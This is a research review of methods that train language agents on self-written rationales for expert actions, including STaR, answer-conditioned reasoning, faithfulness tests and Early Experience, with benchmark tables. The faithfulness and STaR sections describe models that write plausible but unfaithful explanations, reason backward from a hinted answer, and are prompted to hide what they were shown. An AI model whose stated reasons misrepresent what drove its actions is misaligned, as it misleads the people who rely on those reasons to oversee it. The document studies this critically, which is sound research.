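# Training agents on their own explanations of why an expert action is better

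## Learning from expert actions and from explanations of them

A language agent is a language model that acts in an environment, such as a website or a simulated kitchen. The model reads a description of its situation and writes an action as text. A program then carries out the action and returns the result as text. Developers usually train such agents by imitation learning. They collect records of an expert (a person or a stronger model) doing the task, and train the agent to produce the same actions.

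A newer family of methods adds rationales to those records. A rationale is a passage of training text that explains why the expert's action is right, or why it is better than something the agent would have done itself. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model writes the rationales after trying out both actions. Learning the reason along with the action is meant to help the agent apply the reason where no demonstration exists. Whether it does depends on what the rationale contains and whether the trained agent uses it.

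### States, actions and demonstrations

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning. A state is the information the agent has when it chooses an action. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the task and every action and observation so far. *Agentic Critical Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes only the most recent steps. An action is a move such as a click or a call to a software tool, and the environment's response to it produces the next state. The policy is the model, treated as a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. A demonstration is a record of the states an expert passed through and the action the expert took in each, called the expert action.

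Four test environments recur in this work. ALFWorld simulates household chores in text, and the agent moves around and handles objects by choosing from a short list of permitted commands. WebShop is a mock online shop where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a written request. ScienceWorld sets school-level science experiments in text. BFCL, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, tests whether a model picks the right software tools, fills in their arguments and calls them in a workable order. ScienceWorld scores are not directly comparable across papers, because Zhang and colleagues report the share of tasks completed, while Liu and colleagues report an average score out of 100 that gives credit for partial progress.

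### What the imitation loss leaves out

Imitation learning turns the demonstrations into a quantity to minimise. For recorded pairs of a state sᵢ and an expert action aᵢ, the loss is

L(θ) = − Σᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

where π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the policy, with parameters θ, gives to action a in state s. The logarithm of a number near one is near zero, so the loss falls as the policy puts more probability on each expert action.

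A WebShop example from Zhang and colleagues shows how much training on expert actions alone omits. A shopper wants a shirt, preferably red, and has a budget of $20. The expert clicks a blue shirt at $15, while the agent might have clicked a red one at $30. Suppose the policy initially gives the expert's click a probability of 0.5, which adds 0.69 to the loss (in natural logarithms). Training raises the probability to 0.9, and the contribution drops to 0.11. All the other actions now share the remaining 0.1, and the loss is the same whether that probability sits on the red shirt, which breaks the budget, or on the button for the next page of results, which wastes a single step.

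The training pair does not mark the red shirt as a tempting mistake, show the page that clicking it would have opened, or include a reason for passing it over. The state does include the budget, and from enough examples a model might learn that experts stay within it. But it might just as well learn that experts click the first result, if that is also true in the demonstrations.

Imitation learning can still improve an agent substantially. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, it raised the ALFWorld success rate of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from 25.0% with prompting alone to 80.5%. On WebShop, the rate rose from zero to 47.3%. Any benefit from rationales has to be in addition to these gains.

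### Errors in unfamiliar states

An older worry about imitation is that an agent acting alone may reach states the expert never visited. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the standard statement in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*: a policy that errs with probability ε in the states an expert visits can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps of its own. The policy has about an ε chance of making its first mistake at each step, and in the worst case every step after that is also wrong. With a 1% error rate and thirty steps, the expected number of mistakes is 0.3 if the agent stays in the expert's states, but 9 in the worst case. An agent that has clicked the red shirt may be on a page that appears in no demonstration, and it may never have seen an expert go back.

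It is not settled how far this applies to modern models. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied behavior cloning, the plainest form of imitation learning. They proved that the shortfall grows at most linearly with the length of the task under four assumptions: training uses the logarithmic loss given above, the expert always does the same thing in the same state, the model can represent that expert, and all steps share one set of parameters. Growth can still be quadratic if the expert acts partly at random.

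In practice, language agents do drift from the expert's behavior. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared two software-engineering agents with the expert they had learned from, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by running all three repeatedly on ten problems. They converted each run's history into vectors and measured the distance between the agents' histories and the expert's. The gap narrowed slightly until about turn 10, widened sharply until turn 30 and went on widening. This distance is not a count of mistakes, and ten problems is a small sample, but the agents did diverge from the same expert they had trained on. Lauffer and colleagues also point out that the history normally includes the agent's own earlier reasoning. An agent that writes a rationale at every step therefore adds to the state it acts from next,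 for better or worse.

The classic way to teach an agent to recover from its mistakes is DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which the learner acts and the expert says what to do in each state the learner reaches. This requires an expert to be available during training. Rationales that compare actions don't, since they only add descriptions of what wrong actions lead to from the demonstrated states. They are at best a partial substitute, because the agent still gets no practice in recovering.

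### Two ways of training on text

Supervised fine-tuning applies the imitation loss to text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers supply the target text, and training raises the probability of each token given the ones before it. If the target is a rationale followed by the expert action, the model learns to write both. The rationale is usually much longer than the action, so most of the terms in the loss come from the rationale's tokens.

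Reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward trains a model on text it produces itself. A program scores each output, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. In software engineering, the score might depend on whether the finished code passes its tests. Liu and colleagues score whether the model selects the same action as the expert. Li and colleagues describe a tradeoff between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on demonstrations. Fine-tuning provides a signal at every token, but only in states the expert reached. Reinforcement learning trains the model in states it reaches itself, but often provides only one score for a long run.

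Fine-tuning on a fixed rationale trains the model to reproduce that text, including any errors in it. A reward that depends only on the action does not directly reward or penalize the text before it.

### Why this rather than that

Philosophers of science have worked on a slightly different form of the question of what a comparison of two actions should mention. Peter Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) starts from the view that explaining an event means giving its cause. But every event has many causes, and most of them would not satisfy the person who asked. Lipton observes that why-questions often have the form "why this rather than that?", and proposes that the answer must cite a difference between the two cases, namely a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the second.

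Lipton's later essay *Making a Difference* discusses why the philosopher David Lewis went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. An invitation from Monash explains this only if Oxford didn't invite him too. Lewis's wish to be among friends was also a cause of the trip, but he had good friends in both places, so it doesn't explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford.

If a blue shirt and a red shirt are both in stock, availability doesn't explain why an agent should click the blue one rather than the red one, but the price does. If the alternative is a $12 pair of trousers instead, the price explains nothing, and the blue shirt is better because the shopper asked for a shirt. In a question of the form "Why this rather than that?", Lipton calls the "that" the foil, and the choice of foil determines what counts as an answer. This is a good argument for drawing the alternative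 action from the agent being trained, because the rationale then addresses a mistake that agent was liable to make, whereas a foil that nobody would choose would teach it little.

Lipton's account needs some adjustment because it covers why something happened, while a rationale explains why one action is better. The difference a rationale cites therefore has to bear on the goal. Lipton also leaves open what to do when differences favour different options, as with the shirts, where the price counts against the red one but the shopper prefers its colour. A rationale that mentions only the price is correct but incomplete. A full one would add that the budget is a limit and the colour a preference.

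Another of Lipton's difficulties is easier to handle with agents. Lipton's ideal experiment would compare an instance with itself, once with the effect and once without. This is impossible in ordinary life, so we use a similar case for comparison. A simulated shop that can return to an earlier state comes close to the ideal, because developers can click the blue shirt, go back, click the red one, and compare the two resulting pages.

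### Grounded, plausible, informative, faithful

Even a rationale that cites a difference may cite one that does not exist or that did not affect the agent's action. It helps to distinguish four properties.

A rationale is grounded if its factual claims match what the agent observed in the environment. For example, "Both shirts are cotton" is grounded if both pages list cotton, but it doesn't help the agent choose between them.

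An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is true. For example, "The red shirt has sold out in the shopper's size" sounds convincing, but it is ungrounded if no page mentioned sizes.

An informative rationale r must make the expert action a easier to predict than the state s alone does, so that p(a | s, r) is greater than p(a | s), without merely naming the action. "The red shirt costs $45" is informative because it strongly suggests choosing the blue one, but it is false.

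A rationale is faithful if it reflects what determined the model's action. For example, an agent might always click the first search result. The rationale "this one was at the top of the list" would then be faithful, though no shopper would accept it as a reason. If the agent instead wrote "the blue shirt is within the budget and the red one is not", the rationale would be unfaithful, even though it is grounded, plausible and informative.

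In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished plausible explanations from faithful ones, and most later work follows their distinction. They argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also warn that training a system on example explanations favours plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) extends the warning to language models and suggests that training on human ratings may work against faithful explanation. Agents that learn from rationales face the same problem. An agent that writes its rationale before acting is a little better placed than a system that explains afterwards, because the rationale can at least influence the action. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness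 as a matter of degree, which seems right for agents too, since a rationale may guide some choices and accompany others without affecting them.

### How researchers test faithfulness

Reading an explanation will not settle whether it is faithful, so researchers intervene and observe the effect. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) cuts the reasoning off at successive points; if the answer changes, the model was not ignoring the removed part. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) replaces the reasoning with a paraphrase or a version that contains a mistake. Researchers can also change the input, for instance by inserting a word that alters the answer, and check whether the explanation mentions that word. To run a replacement test on the shopping agent, they might swap the two prices in its written rationale and check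 whether it still clicks the blue shirt.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) reports the objection that some of these faithfulness tests measure only whether a model's explanations and answers are consistent, not whether the same internal computation produced both. Nobody can observe the model's true reasoning to check. Sun also finds that training a model to do better on one such measure does not reliably improve its results on the others, so anyone who claims that an agent's rationales are faithful needs to say which test they used.

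## STaR: rationales written with the answer in view

Training a language model on rationales it wrote itself goes back to the Self-Taught Reasoner, or *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Many datasets pair questions with correct answers, but few include the reasoning in between, and paying people to write it is expensive. STaR has the model write it instead. STaR deals with questions rather than actions in an environment, but the question corresponds to an agent's state and the correct answer to the expert action. Zhang and colleagues later used a STaR-style method for agents as a baseline.

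### The loop

The prompt gives the model about ten worked examples, each with a question, a rationale and an answer. The model then writes a rationale and an answer for every question in the training set. A program keeps the rationales that led to correct answers. Developers fine-tune the model on those, have the tuned model write the next batch, and repeat until accuracy stops rising. Each round of fine-tuning starts from the original model to avoid overfitting.

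This is close to reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward. For a question x with correct answer y, the model samples a rationale r and an answer ŷ, and the reward is 1 if ŷ = y and 0 otherwise. The gradient of the expected reward is

∇J = Σᵢ E[ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) · ∇ log p(ŷᵢ, rᵢ | xᵢ) ]

The model learns nothing from an attempt that ends in a wrong answer, because that attempt's term is multiplied by zero. When the answer is right, training makes the whole text more probable, including the rationale.

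Questions the model gets wrong therefore never enter the training set, and progress stops once it solves no new ones. Zelikman and colleagues got around this with a step they called rationalization. They showed the model the failed question again with the correct answer marked, and asked for a rationale that leads to it. One question was where you put your grapes just before checking out, with "grocery cart" marked. The model wrote that the answer should be a place for groceries before checkout, and that a cart makes the most sense. They then removed the mark and trained the model on the question, rationale and answer as if it had never seen the hint.

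In the notation above, the model normally draws rationales from p(r | x), and the hint lets it draw from p(r | x, y). Zelikman and colleagues suggested that p(r | x, y) might be a better distribution to search for good rationales. But the trained model is given only x, and most later criticism of the method concerns that mismatch.

### What the hints added in 2022

STaR's results are dated because they come from GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model far weaker than current systems. On addition problems, STaR reached 89.5% accuracy after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on answers without rationales. One round with hinted rationales raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%. Without hints, the model learned in stages and did badly on sums of one length until it had mastered the next shorter length.

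CommonsenseQA is a set of everyday questions with five options each. Fine-tuning on the answers alone gave 60.0% accuracy, STaR without hints 68.8%, and STaR with hints 72.5%, about the same as a version of GPT-3 thirty times larger. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the figures were 5.8%, 10.1% and 10.7%. The run with hints had ten extra rounds, so the 0.6-point difference is little evidence that hints helped on GSM8K.

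GPT-J did not always reach the right answer, even with a hint. On CommonsenseQA, it solved 78.2% of the training questions unaided and another 8.5% with the hint, about two-fifths of those it had failed. On GSM8K, it solved only another 0.5% of the training questions with the hint, and more than 70% remained unsolved.

### What the filter checks

The filter checks only the final answer. Zelikman and colleagues assumed that rationales leading to right answers are better than rationales leading to wrong ones. That is a fair assumption for addition, where a mistake in the working nearly always makes the sum wrong. But on a question with five options, a random guess passes one time in five, even if the rationale is bad.

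The STaR paper's appendix collects bad rationales that passed. One question asks where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel runs up to its home. The rationale is that squirrels are not small dogs, and the answer is "tree", which is correct. Another rationale is that learning about science would increase knowledge, so the answer is "increased knowledge". A third example comes from a run in which the model saw some hints during training. Billy is waiting for his wife to arrive from France, and the rationale is that people wait for flights at an airport, but the answer is "train station", the marked option. The model had learned that the marked option was always right, and the rationale had no visible effect on the choice.

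Mathematics has the same problem. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) checked a model's correct answers to competition problems by hand and found wrong or incomplete reasoning behind about 8% of them, and behind 30% at the hardest level. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, describe solutions that make little progress for several steps and then state the right result without deriving it. They picked 32 questions on which a small model's correct answers had all been unsound, and gave them to the leading models of the time. Four of GPT-5's 29 correct answers were unsound, as were 12 of o4-mini's 25. Those rates would be lower on ordinary questions.

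Mang and colleagues also had the small model answer without reasoning. The correct answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other unsound solutions. They suspect that the model had memorised many of these answers. If so, a model can rationalize without a hint, and rewarding correct answers reinforces this behaviour.

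Supplying the answer makes wrong reasoning more likely to pass the filter. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tried hinted rationales in preliminary experiments for *Beyond Human Data*, but left them out of their method because they substantially increased the number of right answers with wrong reasoning. A capable model can also nearly always finish on an answer that is already in its prompt, so the filter rejects almost nothing. GPT-J often couldn't do this, so the filter still rejected many of its attempts.

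### A controlled test of the hint

*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether this harms the trained model. Qwen3-8B, an open model, wrote chains of thought (the text a model writes before its answer) for the same 935 mathematics problems under two conditions. In one, it saw only the problem. In the other, it also saw the answer and was asked to reason towards it. The researchers kept only chains with correct answers and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set.

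The model scored 95.2% on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, before this training. It scored 95.1% after training on chains written without the answer and 78.9% after training on chains written with it. On the harder AIME competition problems, the two trained copies scored 71.7% and 44.4%, respectively. The chains written with the answer were shorter, but when Lee and colleagues cut the other chains to the same length, the model trained on them still scored 95.0% on MATH-500.

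Most of the damage came from asking the model to reason towards the answer, and little came from showing it the answer. With the answer still visible, telling the model to derive the result before stating it raised the score to 90.7%, and two more neutral wordings gave 93.7% and 94.3%. The worst training chains were those that stated the answer in their first fifth. The trained model learned to state an answer early, even on new problems where it had no answer to copy.

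Differences in setup may explain why this result seems to contradict STaR, where hints helped. GPT-J had a great deal to learn, while Qwen3-8B could already do these problems. In STaR's final training set for CommonsenseQA, only about a tenth of the questions had hinted rationales, and those questions would otherwise have had no rationale. Lee and colleagues used hinted chains for every problem. They also found no penalty on multiple-choice benchmarks, and CommonsenseQA is multiple choice. Agent tasks are hard to classify this way, because choosing from a short list of permitted commands resembles a multiple-choice question, but working out a plan over twenty steps is more like a derivation.

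### Measuring how far the answer steers the text

Stating the answer early is a crude sign of rationalization, since text can depend on a known answer without mentioning it. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) develops finer measures. In reverse chain-of-thought generation, a model receives a question Q and a finished answer A, then writes the reasoning R that connects them.

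Lexical anchoring is the proportion of the answer's content words that reappear in the reasoning, with extra weight for rare words. Words already in the question don't count.

Trajectory anchoring measures how much the answer helps to predict the reasoning as it unfolds. At each position t, Peng and colleagues take the entropy H of the model's prediction for the next token, which is high when many continuations seem likely. They compute it without the answer and with it, and average the difference:

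A_traj = (1/|R|) Σₜ [ H(next token | Q, R up to t) − H(next token | Q, A, R up to t) ]

A position contributes one bit if two continuations are equally likely without the answer and the answer determines which one comes next. In practice, five positions are sampled in each text.

Probabilistic anchoring runs in the other direction and measures how much the reasoning helps to predict the answer. With ℓ for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens,

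A_prob = [ ℓ(A | Q, R) − ℓ(A | Q) ] / [ −ℓ(A | Q) ]

limited to the range from 0 to 1. An answer that costs 2 bits per token given the question, and 1.5 bits once the reasoning is added, scores 0.25.

This score measures nearly the same thing as how informative a rationale is, except that here a low score is good. Peng and colleagues worry that a high score means the rationale indirectly gives away the answer. They concede that valid reasoning also makes its conclusion easier to predict, so a high score could come from either. LeAct, a method for agents, keeps rationales because they help to recover the expert action.

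### Telling the model to hide the answer

Developers who use hints often tell the model to pretend it hasn't seen them. In *SkillFactory* (2025), the developers include the correct answer in the prompt, tell the model not to mention it, and suggest that the model write that something "does not feel right" and try again. They then discard any response that contains the word "hint".

Peng and colleagues tested instructions of this kind on questions from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. A large model, Qwen3-Max, supplied the answers, and a small one, Qwen3-4B, wrote the reasoning. One prompt asked for an explanation. Another told the model not to reveal the answer, and a harsher version threatened the model with punishment by "the Almighty Ruler". The last row of the table shows their own remedy. On the trajectory and probabilistic scales, 0 is the level of reasoning written without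 seeing the answer, and 50 is the median of the four methods.

| Prompt | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Hide the answer, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the shared vocabulary but raised trajectory anchoring by about a tenth. Peng and colleagues compare this to trying not to think of a white bear, and hypothesize that a model has to keep track of the answer in order to avoid it. They list tests of the model's internals that could check this, but leave them to future work.

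The evidence for the increase is also weak. On Qwen3-8B it nearly vanished, with scores of 49.6 for the plain request and 50.8 and 50.4 for the two hiding prompts. An earlier version of the study reported a similar increase on a different measure, but the authors dropped that measure after a rerun with a better baseline mostly removed the effect and they found that the scores partly tracked text length. The safer conclusion is that telling a model to hide the answer does little to reduce its influence.

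### Writing an outline first

In their remedy, Structural Skeleton-guided Reasoning (SSR), the model first reads the question and answer and writes an outline. Each line has one of eight tags, such as "plan", "infer", "evaluate" or "backtrack", and briefly describes an operation without giving its result, such as "calculate the ratio" rather than "calculate 0.5". The model then writes the full reasoning with the answer still in view, but it has the outline to follow instead.

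Models sometimes left out tags or let results slip into the outline. In a stronger version, SSR-D, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned a large model to keep to the format and had it write 100,000 examples for training smaller models. (The training losses they give for the smaller models include the answer among the inputs at both steps, which is hard to square with the aim of preparing a model to work without it.)

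Outlining first lowered all three scores. The trajectory score fell from 47.5 to 33.3. A score of 0 on that scale represents reasoning written without the answer, so outlining removed about 30% of the answer's measured influence.

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on each kind of reasoning to see how it affects the trained model. ArenaHard has open-ended user requests, with another model scoring the responses. MultiChallenge tests long conversations, and GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

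| Training text | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | not reported | not reported | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Plain request | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Hide the answer | 51.5 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Hide the answer, with threats | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| SSR | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| SSR-D | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

SSR-D scored highest of the trained versions on every test, but on AIME it recovered only about 30% of the score lost in training. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the differences among the first three training texts amount to half a problem.

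Visible answers may not account for all of the fall from 70.0 to 33.3. The training questions contained little competition mathematics, and there is no AIME result for a model trained on the same questions with reasoning written without seeing the answer. Lee and colleagues ran that comparison on their own problems and found a 27-point gap, which suggests that seeing the answer causes a good part of the drop. But they found no penalty on multiple-choice questions, and training on the plain explanations still lowered the score on GPQA-Diamond, which is multiple choice, by 8.6 points. Some of the loss probably comes from the choice of training questions.

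A smaller experiment compared explaining an answer with solving the problem. On ArenaHard, training on a strong model's ordinary reasoning gave a score of 45.2, and training on the best of three attempts gave 46.7. Plain explanations of a finished answer gave 44.0. Adding an outline (SSR) raised the score to 48.2, and also using a specially trained writer (SSR-D) raised it to 55.1. Having the answer didn't help without the outline, and most of the gain came with the trained writer.

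This doesn't make the reasoning faithful, and Peng and colleagues don't claim it does. In one check, they kept the question, swapped in a different answer and had the model write the reasoning again. The change was 0.903 for plain explanations and 0.856 for SSR, where 1 means the two versions had no content words in common. Some change is appropriate, since a different answer needs a different argument, but the text still depended heavily on which answer the model had seen.

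### Why start from a known solution?

The argument for showing the model a solution is that explaining a solution is easier than finding it. *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (Simon, Eble and Radons, 2026) bases a proposal called hindsight hierarchies on this premise. If a problem is too hard for a model to solve, the model may still be able to read a solution and work out the idea behind it, and that idea can then be used as training text.

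They apply this to proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. One model learns three tasks. First, given a theorem and its proof, it writes a detailed plan and condenses it into a one-sentence idea. Second, given only the theorem, it predicts the idea and expands it into a plan. Third, given the theorem, the idea and the plan, it searches for a proof. The model's own explanations of known proofs become the training targets for its predictions, and each round of training is supposed to improve the next round of explanations.

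The premise is plausible, though STaR shows that it depends on the model. Seeing the answer helped GPT-J greatly with sums but hardly at all with word problems. The premise is also not enough by itself, because a proof may depend on a trick that is obvious once you have read it but that nobody would guess from the theorem. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that ideas found in hindsight may be poor targets for prediction.

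A related risk is hindsight leakage, where a rationale includes facts that nobody could have known until after the action. A shopping agent's rationale for clicking on a blue shirt would leak if it cited a size chart that appears only after the click. Simon and colleagues guard against this mainly by prompting for an idea that someone could plausibly have followed from the start, rather than a replay of the proof. Peng's results give reason to doubt that instructions alone are enough. Lee's are more encouraging, since a change of wording undid much of the damage.

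In a further, optional check that doesn't rely on wording, the model writes several plans for a theorem and then tries to prove it with each one, without seeing the known proof. The plan with the best score, based mainly on how often the attempts succeed, goes into the training set if it clears a threshold. This filter is more demanding than STaR's because the plan has to be useful to a solver that can't see the solution. But as Simon and colleagues point out, a high score doesn't prove that the plan helped, since the model might learn to ignore it and prove the theorem anyway. Attempts with no plan would give a baseline. They have written the software and selected 50,523 proofs for training, but they report no experiments, so we don't know whether a model trained this way proves more theorems.

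## Early Experience: explaining why the expert action beats the agent's own alternatives

A model that writes a rationale after being given the right answer as a hint has no new facts to support that answer. An agent can get new facts by acting. If it clicks on a red shirt in an online shop, the shop returns a page whose contents don't depend on what the model predicted. Zhang and colleagues use this in a method they call early experience, in which the agent returns to states from an expert's demonstrations, tries its own actions there and learns from the results. The method doesn't need a score, so it suits websites, where a form may accept a submission without showing whether the details were right.

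The method has two versions. Self-reflection turns the results into rationales for the expert action. Implicit world modeling trains the agent to predict the results and uses no rationales, so comparing the two gives some idea of how much the rationales contribute.

### From a recorded click to a training example

On the page where the expert clicked the blue shirt, the agent in training proposes other actions it might take, usually between two and five. A program removes duplicates, carries out the expert action and each alternative, and records the state that follows each one. Every action has to start from the same page, so *State2State* (2026), which uses self-reflection as a baseline, replays the expert's earlier actions to rebuild the state, then runs each action in its own copy of the environment.

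A language model, usually the one being trained, then writes the rationale. Its prompt contains the situation, the expert action, the alternatives, and the result of each action. The model must analyse the situation and the goal, compare the actions and explain why each alternative may be worse, justify the expert action by its expected outcome, and point out relevant clues, constraints or consequences. The rationale must read as an internal monologue and stay "strictly within the provided information".

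The prompt also specifies from the start that the model should defend the expert action. This is still rationalization, because the model doesn't choose which action is better. If the expert chose badly, the model still has to justify the choice. The method differs from STaR in the evidence the model has for its justification.

In each training example, the input is the state and the target is the rationale followed by the expert action. The input no longer includes the results of the alternatives, so the agent has to produce, from the search page alone, a rationale that was written using the results of both clicks.

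In the formal description, each alternative gets its own rationale, but the prompt lists all the alternatives together. The dataset sizes also suggest one rationale per state. For SearchQA, a set of questions that take several web-style searches to answer, there are 7,691 expert steps and the same number of rationales.

### What the loss teaches

Writing c for the rationale, the loss for self-reflection is

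L(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(c, a | s)

The chain rule of probability splits each term into two parts:

− log p(c, a | s) = − log p(c | s) − log p(a | s, c)

The p(c | s) term of the loss falls as the agent gets better at writing the rationale from the state, and the p(a | s, c) term falls as it gets better at choosing the expert action given the state and the rationale. If a rationale has 120 tokens with an average loss of 0.5 per token, and the click has 8 tokens with an average loss of 0.05, the rationale contributes 60 to the loss and the click contributes 0.4.

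The click is easy to predict because the rationales generally end by naming the expert action, so the agent can copy it from the previous line. The agent makes its choice earlier, at the point in the rationale where it settles on one action. The loss doesn't require the rationale to be faithful, since an agent that picked the blue shirt first and then wrote a comparison to justify it would have just as low a loss.

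Self-reflection also includes some next-state prediction, limited to the results mentioned in the rationale. For example, to write that examining a desk would turn up nothing new, the agent has to predict that result without examining the desk. If nothing in the state indicates a result, a rationale that includes it has hindsight leakage, and the agent learns to assert things it can't know.

Zhang and colleagues mix the new examples with the original demonstrations, without adding rationales to the originals. The WebShop mix has 6,235 examples with a new rationale and 15,464 without. The agent practises both explaining before it acts and acting straight away, so we can't tell from an improved success rate alone how much it relies on its explanations.

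### Did the model see the outcomes?

The general prompt includes the result of every action, but the descriptions of individual environments are less clear. For SearchQA, Zhang and colleagues mention the documents that each search returned. For five other environments, they don't mention what happened when the agent tried the alternatives. For ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, they describe a prompt for explaining why the expert action is preferable "given the current state and available tools". For WebShop and WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on working copies of websites, they mention the state and the permitted actions. For BFCL, they mention the state and the available tools.

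This may be shorthand, since the template is explicit and both *State2State* and Liu and colleagues included the resulting states when they reimplemented the method. But if the outcomes were missing, the rationales in those environments would be little better grounded than STaR's, because the model would be given the alternatives without their outcomes and its objections to them would be guesses.

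The alternatives aren't always the agent's own. In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, if the agent proposes a command that isn't permitted, a random permitted one replaces it. The WebShop data includes random actions, empty responses and some invalid commands to make the difference between good and bad choices clearer. By Lipton's standard, many of these alternatives are poor foils.

Filtering also varies by benchmark. For WebShop, Zhang and colleagues kept only states from demonstrations of fewer than 15 steps, because some of the human shoppers took indirect routes. For BFCL, they discarded rationales that concluded in favour of another action, which reduced the total from 1,264 to 1,200. A similar filter on WebArena-Lite left 3,190 examples from 7,044 expert steps. If the filter accounts for the whole difference, more than half of the model's rationales failed to support the expert action, even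 though the prompt specified which action to defend. The remaining examples probably overrepresent states where the expert's reasons were easy to see.

For TravelPlanner, where the agent fills in an itinerary one item at a time, Early Experience applied no filter, on the grounds that writing the rationale already checks the constraints. That is optimistic, because a model can write that a hotel fits the budget without adding up the costs.

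### Predicting the next state instead

Implicit world modeling uses the same kind of data without asking for reasons. The agent sees a state and an action and learns to produce the state that follows:

L(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(s′ | s, a)

After one pass through this material, the agent trains on the expert actions as usual. The clicks on the blue and red shirts are separate examples, and neither is marked as better. The agent may learn that clicking a product opens its details, but only the demonstrations teach it which product to click. In ALFWorld, the expert action and eight alternatives at each of 21,031 steps yield 189,279 examples.

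The imitation stage is essential because a model trained only to predict the results of actions gets worse at choosing them. When *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) fine-tuned a model only on next states, the model's ALFWorld success rate fell from 13.0% to 2.8%. Learning to predict next states seems to work when imitation follows. *From Word to World* (2025) compared agents trained with imitation and then reinforcement learning with agents that learned to predict next states before these two stages. The extra stage improved the final results on both ALFWorld and ScienceWorld.

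### Results on eight environments

Zhang and colleagues trained three small open models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used the environments already described and Tau-Bench, in which the agent handles customer-service requests from simulated shoppers. The table gives success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, except for SearchQA, where the score measures word overlap with the correct answer. The last column gives the range of gains over imitation across the three models, in percentage points.

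| Environment | Imitation | Next-state prediction | Self-reflection | Gain from self-reflection, three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 | 3.9 to 7.8 |
| ScienceWorld | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 | 3.9 to 13.3 |
| TravelPlanner | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 | 12.8 to 15.0 |
| BFCL | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 4.0 to 8.0 |
| Tau-Bench | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 | 4.4 to 5.8 |
| SearchQA | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 | 0.6 to 2.1 |
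| WebShop | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 | 10.6 to 10.9 |
| WebArena-Lite | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 1.2 to 3.6 |

Self-reflection beat imitation in all 24 combinations of model and environment, but many of the gains are small in absolute terms. The ALFWorld and ScienceWorld percentages all correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 128, so the 4.7-point gain on ALFWorld appears to be six tasks. Chance alone could move either method's score by three or four points. The 3.6-point gain on WebArena-Lite is also six tasks. Chance would be unlikely to favour the same method 24 times, but the 24 results share demonstrations and test tasks, so they are weaker evidence than 24 separate experiments would be.

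Self-reflection's advantage over imitation on ALFWorld may be smaller than the 3.9 points Zhang and colleagues found with Qwen-2.5-7B. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* repeated the comparison with the same model, training it three times with each method and using a stronger model to write the rationales. Self-reflection averaged 83.3% and imitation 82.5%. On the unfamiliar tasks included in those averages, self-reflection had a clearer lead, with 82.3% against 77.6%.

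Next-state prediction did about as well overall as self-reflection. Self-reflection scored higher in 13 of the 24 combinations, next-state prediction in nine, and they tied in two. On WebShop and ALFWorld, agents trained without rationales improved as much as agents trained with them. Self-reflection did better on Tau-Bench and especially on TravelPlanner, where it led by 3.9 to 9.5 points. Zhang and colleagues interpret these results to mean that predicting states helps where the environment behaves consistently, while rationales help where the agent has to reason over many steps and satisfy several constraints.

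The large ScienceWorld gain comes from the 8B model alone, so it fits that interpretation less well than it appears to. The other two models gained 3.9 and 4.6 points, which on average is no more than they gained from next-state prediction.

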